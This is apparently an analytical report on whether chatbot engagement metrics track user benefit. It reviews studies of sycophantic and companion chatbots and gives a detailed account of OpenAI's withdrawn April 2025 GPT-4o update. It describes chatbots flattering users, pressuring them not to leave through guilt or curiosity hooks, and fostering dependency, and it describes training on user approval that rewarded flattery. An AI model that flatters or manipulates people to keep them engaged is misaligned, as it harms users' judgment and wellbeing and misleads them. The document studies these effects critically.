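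Cheng and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 preprint that they had no neutral chatbot for comparison. For the live chats, they instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have disliked being condemned more than they liked being flattered. The live study also didn't establish who was at fault, and someone who had done nothing wrong might be better off without the urge to apologise. The imagined conflicts are stronger evidence of harm in this respect, because the forum's readers had agreed on who was wrong.

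In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added the neutral comparison and followed people for longer. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it twelve times over three weeks. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group felt more understood by the chatbot and found the conversations more helpful. They also became less satisfied with their social lives, rating their real-world interactions 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70.

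That is a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time. The groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The sycophantic group felt better after each conversation, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in overall emotional well-being or intellectual humility. The harm they measured was therefore milder than in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, though the studies measured different outcomes.

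In another of their studies, 500 people had a three-turn conversation with each style of chatbot and chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

Changes in people's intentions matter only if people act on them. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research by Luettgau and colleagues in which people had a 20-minute conversation with a chatbot and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. It also cites an experiment in which people mostly ignored moral advice that came with bad reasons. That tendency may offer little protection against sycophantic replies, which usually come with reasons the user already finds convincing.

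### Companion apps that answer a goodbye with pressure

Sycophancy might make people want to return. A chatbot can also lengthen a conversation more directly, by making it awkward to leave.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) said goodbye to six companion apps 200 times each. GPT-4o played the user in the conversation before each goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies to the goodbye put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz and 57% for Talkie. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, 13.5%, even though Irvine and colleagues had earlier trained its reward models to keep users talking. None of the replies from the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, used such pressure.

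To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either an ordinary farewell or one of five kinds of pressure to stay, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a goodbye and one of these replies from a fictional app, then rated from 0 to 100 how much they would want to stop using it.

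| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every kind of pressure kept people longer, but none did so by making the conversation more enjoyable. The promise of "one more thing" kept people by making them curious. In a repeat of that test with 1,160 people, curiosity was 15 to 18 points higher with the promise than without it, while expected enjoyment barely changed. The other replies worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which the user had sent at least one more message,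 and in 75% of them the user said again that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, including one person who assured a companion that kept pleading that it had been "more than enough".

In a log, this would look like a modest improvement. The promise of one more thing added 82 seconds, or about 9%, to a 15-minute conversation. Only about 12% of conversations contained a goodbye in two of the three sets that De Freitas and colleagues checked, so the average length of all conversations would rise by about 1%. That increase would be statistically significant in a large enough A/B test.

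The return rate might not reveal the problem either. The most effective tactic was also one of the two that didn't significantly increase people's intention to stop using the app. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of moreish content predicts that users will eventually stay away if they regret their visits, but a person who stays another minute and a half out of curiosity may not regret it much. But the experiment tested only one goodbye, and someone who hears about "one more thing" every night could get tired of it. People may also judge a fictional app differently from a companion app they have used for months.

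### Liking a chatbot less while wanting it more

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people long enough to see some of these changes. They used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a language model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it, to make five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The versions ranged in tone from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The researchers assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk with for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

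In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. A company that tested the versions for a day would have overestimated how much people would like the warm ones a month later.

People's attachment didn't fade in the same way. Over the month, users of the warm versions reported being about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than users of the cold versions, and this gap widened. At the end, they also wanted future AI companionship about 6 points more. But the difference in emotional health between the two groups was 0.00 SD, with a margin of error of 0.05 SD either way, so a month of warmth had at most a very small average effect on it.

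Kirk and colleagues call rising sadness at parting combined with falling enjoyment a sign of dependency, and found it in 23% of participants. But if they sorted people only by whether each trend went up or down, random noise would put about a quarter of people in that category. The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence, and it implies one extra case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one.

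They also tested attachment behaviourally by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study. About 44% did, but the warm versions as a group didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones. The evidence that warmth increases attachment therefore comes mainly from what people said about their feelings.

### Continued use that goes with benefit

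Other studies link continued use to better outcomes. ICT&health's *Social chatbots can alleviate loneliness and social anxiety* describes a study in which regular conversations with a social chatbot were associated with a 15% fall in loneliness and an 18% fall in social anxiety. Loneliness fell more among people who told the chatbot about their feelings and experiences in detail.

Chatbot users could become less lonely for other reasons, such as making new friends or getting past a bad month, so a comparison group matters. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive chatbot or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than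 the journal.

A chatbot could also help its users without the heaviest users gaining the most. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) followed 1,284 users of Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. The median user sent 510 messages in 36 sessions over four weeks. After adjustment for starting scores, the number of messages didn't significantly predict any measure of how well users were functioning at the end. Users who sent more messages tended to have a slightly stronger "working alliance", the sense of working together with the chatbot, but message count accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in it.

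This makes sense if people use a support tool for opposite reasons. One person writes a lot because the tool is helping, another because they are getting worse, and a third recovers and stops writing. The total number of messages combines all three cases.

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British politics with a chatbot. The emotional conversations were more engaging in the first session, but after a month the politics group had slightly better emotional health, by 0.06 SD. The politics group also did 0.09 SD better than a separate group who had only one conversation, at the start of the month, while the emotional group did not do better than that separate group. The comparison with the separate group wasn't randomised, and its reported confidence interval (0.08 to 0.25) isn't centred on 0.09, so one of those figures is probably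 wrong. Still, a month of regular use seems to have helped some people slightly when they weren't using the chatbot as a confidant.

More use may also be a good sign when an agent gives useful information. *MATRI* (2026) tested two versions of a maternal health assistant, one that looked up relevant passages before answering and one that recognised the intent of a message. Active users of the look-up version sent an average of 5.3 substantive messages, compared with 3.6 for the other, and came back on more days. The message counts exclude greetings, bare acknowledgements and similar messages, so small talk doesn't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that good answers encouraged more questions, but unclear answers could have done so too. The counts alone can't show whether anyone's health improved.

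### When use and benefit move together

In these studies, longer conversations or a stronger wish to return went against users' interests when the agent achieved them by flattering people, promising to reveal something or encouraging attachment. They seem more likely to accompany a benefit when the extra turns give people something they can use afterwards, such as an answer about a pregnancy. But when researchers measured mental health directly, they most often found that it had no clear relationship with the agent's appeal or the amount of use. An operator can't assume that a more popular version is helping people more, or that it is harming them.

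Relying on stated intentions is another weakness, because what people say and what they do can differ, as in PRISM-X. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments had no chance to return to the chatbot, and De Freitas and colleagues had people rate a fictional app, so nobody could actually quit it. The longer trials by Ibrahim and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues don't show whether people would choose to keep using a chatbot, because the researchers set the number of conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues also paid a bonus to people who completed all twelve.

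Longer studies have followed people without randomly assigning their level of use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with others. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. The company would count them as lost users, although this result suggests they may have been slightly better off. But 63% of the original group didn't answer the second survey, and statistical adjustments could only partly correct for that.

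*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. The study found that lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and that this may have made them lonelier over time. If so, an app could have a high return rate partly because its users are doing badly.

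A month may be too short to detect such a change. Suppose a chatbot lowers its users' emotional health by 0.01 SD a week. After four weeks the decline would be 0.04 SD, which is within the margin of error of Kirk and colleagues' trial, one of the largest so far. After a year at the same rate, it would be about 0.5 SD.

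## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on a small group of live users, who seemed to like it. It finished releasing the update on 25 April. Three days later it began withdrawing it, because the chatbot was flattering people, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. This is the best-documented case of favourable user signals leading to a bad release. OpenAI published an account of its mistakes, and reporters later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

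### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains that the company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals. These include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its other changes included newer data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

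A modest change in weights can make a model favor flattering replies over honest ones. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on thumbs | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favours honesty until the weight on thumbs passes one third, and flattery after that.

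OpenAI then ran its usual checks, and the offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had published a rule that its models should avoid it. Fortune quoted the rule at the time, which was that the assistant is there to help the user, "not flatter them".

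The A/B test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage patterns, and its results were also favourable. The only warning came from the expert staff who talk to each new model before launch. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite their concerns and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

Users started complaining almost immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation). On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

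The complaints don't prove that the A/B test mismeasured what users liked. People who post about a chatbot are not a random sample of its users, and ChatGPT had 500 million a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It's quite possible that most people enjoyed the update, or didn't notice it, and that the minority who complained were right about the fault.

### What employees told reporters

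*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details that OpenAI's account leaves out. OpenAI made many candidate versions and A/B tested a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Staff called the winner "HH".

| | OpenAI's published account | What employees told the reporters |
|---|---|---|
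| A/B test | Users seemed to like the update | Users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back daily (four employees) |
| Testers' doubts | Some were concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off, and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy (three employees for the channel) |

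The accounts may not contradict each other about the testers, since staff could have discussed sycophancy on Slack without recording it as a test result. But the difference affects how much to blame the metrics. If managers heard only that the tone was odd, they had just a vague impression to weigh against good numbers, whereas a warning that the model flattered people would have given them a specific fault they could have measured before launching.

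OpenAI has confirmed that its A/B tests include usage patterns and that it pays attention to how often people return. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters on the record that OpenAI had hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use. Some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that daily and weekly return had become an important measure by April 2025. But the claim that HH itself raised daily return comes from the four employees.

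The version that OpenAI restored, "GG", dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to the reporters these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because it was better than its predecessors at maths, science and coding. The A/B test probably compared HH with GG, which would mean that both models were flattering, HH more so. A/B tests measure the change from the current version, so a product can change a lot over a series of updates that each look like a small improvement.

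Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Not all of these can be attributed to HH, because it was available to everyone for only a few days and some of the crises lasted for weeks or months.

An A/B test of return rate would be very unlikely to detect harm of this kind. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an update doubled that share and every additional person affected stopped using ChatGPT, the return rate would fall by 0.07 percentage points. With a starting rate of 50%, the test would need about 8 million users per group to detect that fall reliably, according to the rough formula for comparing two retention rates. If those people instead came back more often, as some people in the investigation did, the update would look slightly better.

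### OpenAI's case for return

In its August 2025 statement on what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI gave a commercial reason for caring more about whether users return than about how long they spend in the product. It said its interests match its users' because people whom ChatGPT really helps will use it for more tasks and subscribe "for the long haul".

This argument is reasonable, because a company that sells subscriptions has some reason to care whether its product is still useful in six months, whereas one that sells adverts by the minute has a reason to waste people's time.

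But tracking return rate did not stop OpenAI from releasing a flattering model in April. If the four employees are right, return rate was one of the reasons OpenAI chose that version, HH. People can also subscribe to a chatbot because it flatters them, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments the flattering version was the one people expected to use again.

A defender of return rate could argue that the test was too short. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and users might have tired of constant praise within a month or two. Nobody can check whether they would have, because OpenAI withdrew HH within days. The April update is therefore evidence against relying on daily return in a brief test, but much weaker evidence against relying on monthly return over half a year.

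### Selecting for return without training on it

A company can push its models towards whatever brings people back even if it never trains them on return rate. Suppose engineers change a model to improve its maths or memory, and the changes happen to make some versions more flattering. If the company releases only versions that do well on return rate, the flattering ones have an advantage, and the next round of versions starts from the winner. Like an animal breeder, the company doesn't need to know why one version does better than another.

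The pressure from each release is weak, because a decision to launch or not carries at most one bit of information and a choice among five versions carries about 2.3. Training uses far more information. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day.

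Even weak selection for flattery can add up over several releases. Suppose five versions differ independently in helpfulness and flattery, and both traits contribute equally to the return rate. Picking the version with the highest return rate raises each trait by about 0.8 standard deviations on average. If each winner becomes the starting point for five new versions that vary as much as the last five, flattery will be about 4 standard deviations higher after five releases. Helpfulness will have risen just as much, so the company will also have many real improvements to cite.

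The objection therefore depends on whether versions differ in flattery, and on whether an earlier check removes the most flattering ones. In April the versions evidently differed, and OpenAI's earlier checks didn't screen for flattery. But we can't tell from HH how much damage selection does alone, because OpenAI had also trained it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training probably produced most of the flattery, and the A/B test then failed to filter it out and may have favoured it.

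### What OpenAI has changed

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some updates early.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, describes scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, and found 69% less of it among free users and 75% less among paying users. The A/B test in April had measured whether users liked the replies, but not whether the replies were flattering.

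These figures also have a weakness, because OpenAI trained the model to do well on a sycophancy score. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that subtler flattery is a large improvement for now, but warns that such training could eventually teach models to flatter people without their noticing. Users would then be even less likely to complain.

Later checks cover more than flattery. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test for emotional reliance in October 2025. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) include mental health tests with simulated users and a section on performance in cases that users flagged. Using flags to find difficult cases is safer than using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, provided that something other than the user's approval determines whether the new reply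 is right.

It is much less clear that OpenAI now gives less weight to whether users return. After the rollback it promised to favour long-term satisfaction, and in August it said that it had changed how it uses feedback, without giving details. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This goal doesn't prove that OpenAI went back to flattery, since it could be met with better answers or by attracting new users, but it does put staff under pressure to raise the same kind of measure on which HH had reportedly done well.

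Schechner and colleagues reported that Altman told staff in December to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". They write that he believed the company had dealt with the worst problems of this approach and could now benefit from its effect on daily use. The commercial pressure continued into 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed a report that ChatGPT had missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. In June, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presented more frequent use as a sign that people had "deepened" their use.

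### How much one case can show

The April update shows that users' ratings and preferences, and probably their return rate, can all favour a version with a serious fault, but it doesn't show how often this happens. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. Outsiders can't tell how often these signals were right without the A/B results for all five and for the versions OpenAI rejected. The case is well known partly because the flattery was so blatant that users spotted it within a weekend. A milder version might have passed the same checks and stayed in use.
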